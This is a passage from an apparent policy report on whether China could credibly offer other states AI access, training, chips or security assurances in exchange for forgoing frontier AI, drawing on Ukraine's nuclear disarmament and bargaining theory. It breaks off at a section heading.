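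China helped Ukraine less than the two Western signatories did and harmed it far less than Russia did. All of them treated the written assurance as a minimum and decided what else to do according to their interests at the time. Ukraine was still willing to include China among the guarantors of a peace deal during talks in Istanbul in March 2022. According to drafts that The New York Times later published, Russia wanted any response to a new attack to require the agreement of every guarantor, including Russia itself. Zlenko had noticed the same flaw in 1995. In August 2025 Zelensky rejected China as a guarantor, citing its lack of support for Ukraine and its supply of drones to Russia.

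By November 2026 Washington was offering Ukraine guarantees based on NATO's Article 5. The American envoy Jared Kushner claimed that Moscow could accept them, according to NDTV's *US Says Russia "Comfortable" With NATO-Like Security Guarantees For Ukraine*. Zelensky doubted that he and the Americans meant the same thing by Article 5. Fakti.bg's *Kushner speaks of historic breakthrough with Moscow, Zelensky warns of serious discrepancy* reported that he took it to mean partner forces on Ukrainian soil, but Putin still rejects foreign troops there.

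### From warheads to AI

A state asked to forgo frontier AI would face timing similar to Ukraine's. Ukraine sent its last warhead to Russia in June 1996, and the promises it received were tested in 2014, after all the leaders who made them had left office. Ukraine received the payment for its uranium and the American money for dismantling missiles while the weapons were leaving, so later governments could not take either back.

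A negative assurance on AI would probably be the easiest promise for China to make. China still tells members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that states which have given up nuclear weapons are entitled to live free of nuclear threats, and its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Chinese Delegation on the Issue of Negative Security Assurances* (2025) called a deal on negative assurances "low-hanging fruit". The same reasoning could cover states that give up frontier AI, though China has not said so. Such a promise would protect them only from China.

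Ukraine also had more to bargain with than most states asked to forgo frontier AI would have. It held weapons that both Washington and Moscow urgently wanted removed, and inspectors could count the missiles as they left. Those other states would be giving up something they had not yet built, so they could expect less in return.

A positive assurance would be much harder to copy, because there is no agreed definition of an AI attack. Nearly everyone would recognise a nuclear explosion, but the victim of an AI intrusion might not notice it for months. Governments would also disagree about whether AI had been decisive, for example if it had only found the weaknesses that human hackers then exploited.

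China and the United States already accuse each other of ordinary hacking, and no international body settles these disputes. At the briefing where Wang answered the question about Ukraine, he also endorsed a Chinese security company's claim that the US National Security Agency had attacked 403 targets in 47 countries and regions. If China promised to seek sanctions against any state that attacked a partner with AI, it would first have to accept that an attack had happened and who was responsible. With Ukraine, China avoided saying even whether a public nuclear alert counted as a threat. An AI assurance worded like the 1995 one would leave Beijing far more room to say that nothing had triggered it.

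## What could China offer in AI, and could it take the offer back?

China can promise a state access to AI more easily than protection from it, because access doesn't require the two governments to agree on what counts as an attack. China has offered developing countries help with AI since 2023, and Chinese companies publish most of the strong models that anyone can download. Beijing could withdraw some of this help quickly, but some would be very hard to take back. Beijing has also objected since then to anyone holding back other countries' AI, so it would be awkward for it to back a request that states forgo frontier AI.

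### From principles to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing summit for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In this set of principles, China said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others from developing AI, and the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The principle on interference comes close to the promise a small state would want about coercion, but it is general and binds nobody.

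Offers of practical help followed in 2024. In July the United Nations General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In September Wang Yi presented an AI capacity-building plan in New York. Most of the plan lists what countries should do together, such as connecting their digital infrastructure and improving AI literacy. Its most concrete promise was ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025.

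Premier Li Qiang went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan there, and Li proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, according to Fudan University. In the action plan, China called for help with data centres and computing power in poorer countries, cross-border open-source communities, and a graded system for managing AI risks. The plan included no budget or specific number of chips.

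Li's organisation now exists. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although the organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July with a Chinese assistant foreign minister present (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 12 August, Wang Yi counted 38 founding states.

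Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes the terms of the agreement in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). WAICO has a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Sytnik also points out that WAICO has no standing body of independent scientists, though it intends to help harmonise technical standards, and that the agreement sets no limit on the share of WAICO's funding that may come from one donor.

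Each of WAICO's 38 members has one vote, which on paper is a real gain for a state that wants a voice in the rules. A decision takes 26 votes, and China's vote counts the same as Togo's. But China hosts the headquarters and is the member best able to pay for it, so its officials will probably shape most proposals before anyone votes. WAICO's rules would also not bind the United States. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, leaves open whether members will get genuine pluralism or end up adopting Chinese standards.

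China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026), and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two. Many founders had not finished ratifying the agreement when Sytnik wrote in the autumn.

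WAICO's members have already met in Beijing, where an Iranian diplomat asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access among WAICO's stated objectives. The diplomat's request suggests that membership does not yet provide much access to computing power or models.

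China also works through regional groups. It set up an AI centre with BRICS in 2024 and has another with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the southern city of Nanning. In July 2026 Xi said that China wanted to cooperate on AI with ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)). Beijing has promised centres for applying AI, and Sytnik adds that 30 countries are to receive MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. These are useful to a poor country, but none of them would replace a frontier model for a country that could have built one.

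### Does a higher rank bring more?

WAICO's members hold different ranks among China's partnerships. They include the all-weather partners Pakistan, Belarus, Ethiopia, Uzbekistan and Venezuela, as well as Kazakhstan, the "permanent" partner. Brazil, Indonesia and Iran are comprehensive strategic partners, Georgia and Oman are strategic partners, and Cuba has no partnership label. Every member has an equal vote. Hungary, an all-weather partner, has not joined, and neither has any other member of the European Union.

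The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation covers a similar range of relationships, from Russia and Pakistan to India. In a statement on AI by the organisation's leaders, members offer resources for one another's AI investment projects "on a voluntary basis" (Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). The statement makes no firmer commitment to Pakistan than to India.

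China made a slightly firmer commitment to Russia. In a joint statement of May 2024, the two governments agreed to consult regularly on AI and open-source technology and to coordinate their positions in international bodies. The strongest security clause in their 2001 treaty is also a promise to consult. No published agreement between China and a partner of any rank is known to promise a fixed quantity of chips, or access to a particular model for a set number of years. Some partners may have better terms in commercial contracts, which governments seldom publish.

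China's partners with the money to attempt frontier AI have mostly stayed out of WAICO, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates belong to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that tries to reduce dependence on China for AI and chips, and Saudi Arabia is building its AI infrastructure through agreements with American companies. The United States has also relaxed its chip restrictions for the Emirates after they supported it in the Iran war, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Any Chinese offer to the Emirates would have to compete with that easier access to American chips.

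Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO a month later. WAICO's agreement permits this, but Washington has drafted a warning that it may expel states from Pax Silica if they join a rival Chinese system. The warning was still a draft when Sytnik described it. If Washington carries out the threat, a state that accepts Chinese help with AI may lose access to American chips, so the help would need to be worth more than what the state lost.

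### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are China's best AI export. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (July 2026), Chinese laboratories produce practically all up-to-date open language models, and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is the best open model in the world by some measures. Xinmei Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that GLM-5.2 was quickly closing the gap with the frontier. Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, a larger open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The strongest closed American models are still ahead, but most government offices do not need them to translate letters or sort tax returns.

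China could also supply almost any number of copies, because copying a model costs next to nothing. But the recipient needs computers to run it, and a model the size of Kimi K3 will not fit on a few ordinary servers. A poor country may therefore own a copy that it can't afford to use at scale.

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. If Beijing ordered Z.ai to take GLM-5.2 off its website, copies would remain on computers all over the world. A state that had downloaded the model could keep using it through any quarrel with China, so it would not have to trust Xi or his successors, as it would with a Chinese security promise.

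The same fact makes an open model useless for enforcing a deal. Suppose a state accepted Chinese models in return for forgoing frontier AI, and China later caught it secretly training a frontier system. China could not switch off the models it had already released. It could stop publishing new ones, but that would also punish every other user, including states that had kept their word. And if the models are free to everyone, the state could have used them without signing a deal.

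A country that starts from a published model also needs much less computing power to reach a given level of capability than one that starts from nothing. Its engineers can train the model further on their own data, use its output to teach another model, or study how its makers built it. This would weaken a treaty that restricts training runs by size. Inspectors who counted only the operations performed on the country's own chips would miss the far larger number that Moonshot or Z.ai had already performed to train the downloaded model.

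China could reduce the problem by giving weights to partners privately instead of publishing them. It could then leave out states that had promised nothing and refuse the next version to a partner that cheated. But it could not recall a version it had already delivered, just as it cannot recall a published model, and any recipient might leak the weights. Partners would also rely on China for every improvement, as they would with a service that China can cut off.

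### Beijing's second thoughts

The supply of open models may also shrink. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, closed and open. Participants also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models, which would make sense, since limits on those already published would achieve little.

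In his speech in Shanghai ten days later, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but his next heading called for "security and controllability". Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, points out this pairing in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and reads it as an old formula under which the government insists on having both development and security. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

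In October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed changes to the list of technologies whose export China restricts. According to Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 23 of the 40 technologies in the draft concern AI. They include the core technology of models trained on important Chinese data, and of models that reach certain thresholds. The thresholds are 10^26 arithmetic operations in training (ten times the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk), two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Shivam does not make clear whether a model must pass one threshold or all of them. Kimi K3 already exceeds the parameter limit, so if one is enough, Moonshot would probably need permission to publish a successor of the same size.

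Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. The commerce ministry calls the controls targeted and says that most AI technologies will remain open to export. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow, though it is not doing so now. Even if officials grant every licence, a foreign government can no longer assume that the next strong Chinese model will be free to download.

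If China starts to license its best models, it can offer a partner a licence that others don't get. It could not make that offer while the models were free to all. A state bargaining with China might see this as an opportunity, but it would be forgoing frontier AI for something it could have downloaded for free the year before.

### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance kept their best models closed in 2026, so foreign customers could use them only through hosting. Hosting also suits small states because they don't need their own data centres. Computing power limits these exports, because every foreign request takes up chips that could have served a Chinese customer.

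A developer can cut off access to a hosted model at once. American companies have done this to Chinese users, including OpenAI, which told developers in China in June 2024 that it would block their access to its models and did so about two weeks later. There is no known case of Beijing ordering a Chinese company to do the same to a foreign government, but it has used export licences as leverage with other goods. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, China's commerce ministry began to require export licences for several rare earths. A shortage of magnets then forced Ford to halt production at a Chicago factory.

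The October draft would let foreigners go on using hosted Chinese AI models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without any new licence. China could later cut off this access, unlike the kind the draft would restrict. The ministry says its concern is technology leaving the country, which a hosted service largely prevents. Whatever the motive, it would become easier for a partner to depend on China and harder to keep anything if the relationship failed.

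Hosting also exposes the customer's data, so a finance ministry that drafts its budget on a Chinese company's servers could be giving the company access to the draft. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and a careful partner would assume that Beijing could ask to see the draft too. The partner could instead ask to run the closed model on machines inside its own borders, cut off from the internet. That would solve much of the privacy problem and prevent a sudden shutdown, but updates and repairs would still come from China, and Chinese companies would have to trust the partner not to copy their most valuable product.

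### Chips and computing capacity

China's offer is weakest in advanced AI chips, which rich partners want most. At the July conference in Shanghai, Huawei exhibited the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many of its own chips into one machine. Huawei says a full system contains 8,192 chips and, according to InfoCom, that it is meant for large data centres and for training large models. Connecting so many chips makes up for each one being weaker but uses more electricity. The extra electricity use matters less in the Gulf than in most places.

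China struggles to make enough AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Kessler had a policy to defend, and output has probably grown since, but demand in China has grown too. Nvidia, the dominant AI chipmaker, has told its shareholders that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, so Chinese buyers turn to Huawei and its domestic rivals. The tighter American rules of November 2026 are likely to make them rely on Chinese suppliers even more.

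Huawei has offered only small numbers of chips abroad. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company was trying to sell a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more. Even if China were willing, it could therefore give a partner enough computing power to run models for the partner's ministries and some of its businesses, but hardly enough to match what the Emirates can buy from America.

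The United States can also obstruct these sales. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 of the chips, and her office withdrew the statement within about a day. A partner that depends on American banks or cloud companies may lose what China offered because of American pressure, even if China is still willing to supply it.

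Chips that China has already delivered would stay in the recipient country. Beijing could still refuse to send spare parts, new software and engineers, and a cluster as complicated as Huawei's would deteriorate over months without them. Beijing could cut off rented time in a Chinese data centre as easily as access to a hosted model.

Delivering chips would also be an odd way to reward a state for forgoing frontier AI, since a treaty might cap those same chips. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that received civil nuclear technology accepted inspectors, who checked that none of the material went into weapons. A similar arrangement for AI would need inspectors in the data centres. The partner would have to accept them from China, from both superpowers together, or from a body such as WAICO, which has no inspection powers now.

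### Training people

Xi's clearest offer in July 2026 was 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries. In Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), scholars at Tsinghua University discussed the places as one of the conference's main results. The offer is bigger than the ten programmes of 2024, but it averages fewer than 40 places for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations.

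Quality is harder to judge, since a two-week seminar for officials and a doctorate at Tsinghua both count as training. China could plainly offer better than seminars, since it educates more AI researchers than any other country and a scholarship programme for a few hundred foreign doctoral students would cost it very little.

China cannot take back what people have learned. It can close its universities to future students, and a small country may also lose its best graduates to better-paid jobs abroad. Like open-weight models, the training that lasts would also help a state build its own AI. If the agreement fell apart, a government would need a generation of engineers like those trained in Beijing to restart a frontier programme.

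A partner would therefore do best to ask for both published models and trained people, which it would still have after a quarrel with China, and hosted models, which would perform better as long as relations were good. China has more reason to offer hosted models, because it can only punish cheating with something it can withhold.

### Could China ask others to stop?

All of this assumes that Beijing would be willing to make the request, which would go against its public position. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that Xi said in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo effort. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. In their 2024 joint statement, China and Russia condemned the use of technological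 monopolies to obstruct other countries' AI development. A Chinese commentary summarised in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts China's open and inclusive path with an American one based on export controls.

Asking Brazil or Indonesia to give up frontier AI while China kept its own would contradict nearly all of this. Read literally, the 2023 initiative gives Brazil the same right to develop AI as China. Opponents in Brasília could quote Xi against the proposal, and so could the United States.

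China has reversed itself on a similar question before. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, saying it wanted to break the superpowers' nuclear monopoly, and for years it attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a device to preserve that monopoly. In 1992 it joined the treaty as a recognised nuclear power, and it now defends it. China changed its position after it had its own weapons and had begun to share the other nuclear states' worry about who would get them next. Beijing may come to think the same way about AI, though the change on nuclear weapons took 28 years.

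China could word the offer in ways that would embarrass it less. It could back a limit that applied to every country, itself included, as Scher and colleagues propose. A partner giving up frontier AI would then not be accepting an inferior status, because all countries would have the same duty not to develop some kinds of AI, as well as the same right to develop the rest. China could also present the limit as a safety measure, since Xi already asks that AI remain under human control and the 2025 action plan calls for managing risks by grade. A rule against the riskiest systems fits that language fairly well, but it would fit less well if it bound only the countries that had not yet built such systems.

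WAICO is badly suited to negotiating such a limit. It deals only with civilian AI, so a military laboratory would fall outside its remit. Its members joined to get more AI, and 13 votes could block a two-thirds majority if all 38 took part. The United States, the other frontier power, is not a member. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited it to join in November (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*), but there is no sign that it will.

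The October draft on exports shows a more practical attitude. Beijing evidently thinks some models are too powerful, or too valuable, to let foreigners copy freely. In July, Levi Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) described both governments as tightening control over frontier AI. Keeping its own technology at home is different from asking other states not to build theirs, and China can defend that distinction. But Washington also describes its chip controls as narrow and aimed at security, and China has never accepted that excuse.

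No Chinese official is known to have said publicly whether China would ask a partner to forgo frontier AI or what it would give in return, and no Chinese scholar is known to have worked out such a bargain. Yan Xuetong's idea of a joint guarantee for North Korea is similar in form but concerns nuclear weapons. Some Chinese scientists have accepted limits on AI itself. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in proposing red lines for every country, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They did not discuss compensation.

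Sytnik asks whether China can keep representing developing countries while it is one of the two leading AI powers, or whether WAICO will become a bargaining chip with the United States. An agreement between the two powers to stop other states from building frontier AI would be the hardest test of this, because China would have to present it to the same governments it has told since 2023 that nobody may hold them back.

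## Which promises could China make believable, and by what means?

If Beijing asked a state to forgo frontier AI, the state would want to know whether China would still keep its promises ten years later. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with American promises in mind. Their reasoning also applies to China and suggests that a careful government should believe some Chinese promises much more readily than others.

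### Why announcements persuade so little

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor either cannot abandon or can abandon only with significant losses. An announcement alone doesn't qualify, because a government loses nothing by abandoning it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that a government that would fight for a partner and one that would not both gain from saying they would, because the words might deter an attacker. The attacker knows this, so in Fearon's model it makes the same demands whatever the government announces. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but Germany's leaders had already decided to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

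Xi's promise to "firmly support" Venezuela's sovereignty had the same weakness. He could have used those words whether he planned to help Maduro or only to protest.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a promise more believable. It can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example to mobilise troops, which suggests that it cares about the outcome because it can't get the money back. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, usually because its own public would punish it. Tied hands give it a reason to keep its word in a crisis, whereas sunk costs show only what it wanted when it spent the money. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model also never bluff by either method, though Fearon acknowledged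 that real leaders don't always fit this result.

China spends a good deal on its partnerships up front but does very little that would make it harder to back out later. Partnership labels and summits cost almost nothing. Loans and railways are expensive, but a lender expects to get its money back, so they are better evidence of commercial interest than of a willingness to fight. China's loans to Venezuela, mostly made before 2015, did not lead it to protect Maduro a decade later.

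China would find it harder than a democracy to bind itself to its promises. The Communist Party controls the press and faces no competitive elections, so a leader who abandoned a partner would have little to fear from the public. Chinese nationalists might be furious with a leader who gave way over Taiwan, but probably not with one who let down a Gulf monarchy.

Foreign governments could also lose trust in China, but Beijing has limited that risk by denying that it owes its partners protection. After the attacks on Venezuela and Iran, Nicholas Burns, a former US ambassador to China, called China a "feckless friend" to its authoritarian allies. Feigenbaum (2026), in *Beijing Doesn’t Think Like Washington*, replied that China deliberately avoids binding commitments to distant countries and that its partnerships carry no presumption of obligation. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization,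 a Beijing think tank, has made a similar argument, according to Sinica Podcast. If they are right, China's reputation suffered little over Iran because it had never claimed to be Iran's protector. But then China's concern for its reputation gives the next partner no assurance of protection.

China may be less unusual in avoiding binding commitments than it appears. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that the United States also avoided tying its hands during the Cold War, because any government fears having to fight "the wrong war", and that even American alliances are flexible commitments. This narrows the difference between an alliance and a Chinese partnership but doesn't remove it. An American president who abandoned Japan would have to reckon with the reactions of dozens of other treaty allies, while China's only treaty ally is North Korea.

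### What an unreliable benefit is worth

A simple calculation shows how much doubt reduces the value of a promise. The numbers are invented.

Suppose a partner promises a state AI services worth 10 a year. A benefit next year is worth slightly less than the same benefit now, so the state multiplies by a discount factor of 0.95 for each year it must wait. It also believes that each year there is a chance *p* that the services will continue for another year, and that once they stop they will not return. This year's services count as 10, next year's as 10 × 0.95*p*, the following year's as 10 × (0.95*p*)², and so on. The whole series adds up to

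10 / (1 − 0.95*p*).

| Yearly chance that the benefit continues | Value of the promise today | Chance that it lasts ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100% |
| 0.99 | about 168 | about 90% |
| 0.9 | about 69 | about 35% |
| 0.7 | about 30 | about 3% |

A one-in-ten risk each year therefore removes about two-thirds of the value. A partner with a poor reputation can also raise the value of its promise more by becoming more reliable than by offering more services. If *p* is 0.7, doubling the services to 20 a year raises the value from 30 to 60, while raising *p* to 0.9 without adding services raises it to 69.

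If the state values its own AI programme at 100, it should accept the services only if *p* is at least about 0.95. Otherwise it should ask for something it can keep. At a *p* of 0.9, a single payment of 70 in advance is worth slightly more than 10 a year. This is one reason Ukraine did well to collect its uranium money while the warheads were leaving.

The formula suits a steady benefit such as access to AI. It makes a promise of defence look better than it is, because such a promise can go untested for twenty years and then fail when it is needed. Nobody can measure *p* for China, though a government that signs such a deal is implicitly guessing its value.

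### When the patron pulls ahead

The chance *p* may also fall because of the bargain itself. Fearon showed that even two states that understand each other perfectly can miss a deal both would prefer to a fight when one of them is about to become stronger. The rising state may sincerely promise moderation, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the other state will have to agree. Even if the other state doesn't fear an attack, its fear of "the peace it will have to accept" later is enough to prevent a deal.

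Fearon's example is Finland in 1939, when Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him to stop there once he held a better position, and the two sides fought a costly war that neither wanted.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power make such deals fail. While it is still weak, the rising state has to persuade the other state to wait by promising it future benefits. But it cannot credibly promise more than it would want to give once it is stronger. If that is less than the other state could get by acting now, the other state acts now.

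In Powell's simplest version, a war would destroy a share *d* of the disputed goods, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states are patient, bargaining fails when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the goods, bargaining fails when Δ is more than 25 percentage points, as in a rise from 50 to 80 percent. If the increase is smaller, a deal is possible because both states want to avoid the destruction.

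*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to the leading powers and concludes there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. A middle-sized state would be very unlikely to attack China. It would instead act early by refusing the bargain, or by accepting it and keeping a secret laboratory.

After a state gave up its frontier AI programme, its engineers would leave and its chips would age, while China's laboratories continued their work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that China, the nearest pursuer, is about seven months behind the United States. A state that had stopped for five years would be much further behind. If China then cut the promised services by half, the state could threaten to restart its programme, but the threat would not worry Beijing much.

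China would, however, be paying to stop another country from building something dangerous, and its reason to pay might grow stronger as AI improved. Developers also need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so a state that had stopped could still build an older frontier system fairly cheaply, and that system might be dangerous enough for China to keep paying. But the best remedy would be for China to accept a limit too, as Scher and colleagues propose. Its lead over the other state would then grow more slowly, and its other promises would be easier to believe.

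### Defence

A promise to defend the state is the least believable of the five. China has signed no defence treaty since 1982, and it sent no troops in any of the four recent wars. A breach would at least be obvious, because anyone could see whether China had sent troops.

As those wars suggested, China's interest in keeping the promise would depend mostly on where the partner was and who attacked it. Feigenbaum locates China's core security interests in East Asia, so a neighbour such as Kazakhstan could put more trust in Chinese protection than Brazil could. An attack by the United States would be the hardest test. Chatham House's *China’s economic statecraft has been exposed by US attacks on Iran* (2026) judged that Beijing saw far less use in its ties with Tehran and Caracas than in better relations with the Trump White House. Washington had hundreds of Chinese companies on its trade blacklist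 and could start another trade war. China would have the same reasons to hold back under a defence treaty, but it would lose something by breaking the treaty.

### Arms, intelligence and economic support

China has a better record of supplying weapons, especially to Pakistan, although no published agreement fixes how much it must provide. It often has its own reasons to continue, since arms sales earn money and can keep a rival busy. A promise of equipment is also worth more than a promise of warnings, because a partner would notice if a shipment of missiles failed to arrive but might never learn that China had withheld intelligence. For example, China might see an AI-driven intrusion into a partner's power grid and keep quiet because the intruder was Russian.

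Trade is the steadiest support China gives. Seiwert reports in *China offers its partners economic lifelines and diplomatic cover* that China now takes more than 40 percent of Russia's oil exports. In 2025 the two countries settled over 99 percent of their trade in yuan or roubles, which protected it from sanctions that work through the dollar. She also counts diplomatic support, such as China's backing for Iran's entry into the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2023 and BRICS in 2024, as a real benefit. Such help would be more useful to a state that feared American sanctions than to one that feared American bombing. The trade lasts because China profits from it, so it might shrink if the partner's oil became easy to replace.

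### Access to AI

China could make a fairly believable promise of access to AI, because its companies want foreign customers and a promise that earns China money needs less enforcement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing AI resources could persuade states that are not at the frontier to join an agreement, and that leading states may like the idea because it increases their share of the world market. But China has not yet guaranteed any partner a specific amount of computing power or a particular model.

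The partner would notice at once if a service stopped, but it might not notice if China gave it a weaker model than Chinese customers got, or answered its requests more slowly during a dispute. A contract could deal with this by requiring, for example, that the partner's model score within a few points of the best one on sale in Shanghai on a named benchmark, and by letting the partner run the test itself. But Beijing is considering tighter control over its best models, so the promise would be most reliable for ordinary ones.

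### No coercion

China's strongest written promises are those against coercion. Its promise never to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states has no exceptions, and its treaty with Russia rules out economic and other pressure. But it put pressure on South Korea in 2017 and has used export licences for rare earths as leverage. A promise not to coerce with AI would become more tempting to break each year, as the partner's ministries came to depend on Chinese models.

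Powell's argument applies most strongly to this promise, since the other state, by keeping its own promise, would leave China strong enough to break this one. Outsiders would often be unable to tell a deliberate cut-off from a technical fault, or a state intrusion from a criminal one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) leaves for future research how a country with powerful AI could credibly commit to respecting the sovereignty of others. The unsolved parts include how to verify such commitments and how to make sure they cover only reasonable demands.

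A state could make China's promise more useful by narrowing it to acts that the state could prove. For example, "China will not interrupt the service without 180 days' notice" is easier to check than "China will not apply pressure".

### A voice in the rules

WAICO's written rules give each member an equal vote, and China has an interest in respecting this because it wants to lead the developing countries. The organisation is too new to have a track record. All members would see an open breach, such as Beijing ignoring a vote that went against it. A quieter breach is more likely, in which the great powers settle the important questions among themselves and then bring the result to WAICO.

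On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, the United States and Russia held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. Their talks covered Korea, Ukraine and the Middle East and produced a peace declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). China's ambassador in Seoul, Dai Bing, rejected the nickname "Yalta 2.0", a reference to the 1945 conference at which the Allies decided much of Europe's future without most Europeans present. Ukraine and the two Koreas could reasonably wonder whether the comparison fits.

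### A ratified treaty

The easiest way for China to strengthen any of these promises is to put it in a published treaty that its legislature ratifies. China would give up little by signing, but it would lose more by breaking a text that every other partner could read. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat binding a government and revealing its intentions as alternative ways institutions matter. A treaty can do a little of both. Even if no court can enforce it, other states can see whether Beijing accepts a precise article or insists on a vague one, and a joint statement would not have given them that information.

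Non-alliance rules out only treaties that oblige China to fight, so China could still make other promises by treaty. The main limit of such a treaty is that it would not stop the balance of power from shifting. It would make breaking a promise more embarrassing, but a much stronger China might decide it could bear the embarrassment.

### Stationed forces

A patron can also station its own soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them. The United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that was too small to stop the Soviet army, on the theory that American deaths would force Washington to fight. The political scientist Slantchev argues that such military moves both use up resources whether or not war follows and make it harder for the state to back down.

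The evidence for such deployments is mixed. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, identified all 23 publicly known foreign deployments of nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000 and found no measurable effect on attacks against the host countries. Having a nuclear-armed ally did deter attacks, and a public commitment worked equally well whether or not the ally stationed weapons in the country. The result may understate the value of deployments, because the superpowers tended to put weapons in the places they thought most threatened. The study is also mainly about bombs, which their owners can fly home, rather than soldiers. Still, it suggests that Chinese troops without a Chinese promise would be less useful to a state than a promise without troops.

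China could station forces abroad without formally giving up non-alliance, as it does in Djibouti. It already describes large joint exercises as compatible with the policy. After Chinese and Russian forces practised air and missile defence near Qingdao in July 2026, a defence ministry spokesman said that their cooperation followed the principles of "non-alliance, non-confrontation, and not targeting any third party", according to Global Times' *China urges relevant parties to view China-Russia military co-op objectively, rationally* (2026). But a garrison meant to draw China into a war would contradict the main reason for the policy, whatever Beijing called it. It would also put the host at risk. Soviet missiles in Cuba brought on the 1962 crisis that they were supposed to prevent, and an American president might see a Chinese garrison in the Gulf much as Kennedy saw those missiles.

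### Computing capacity on the partner's soil

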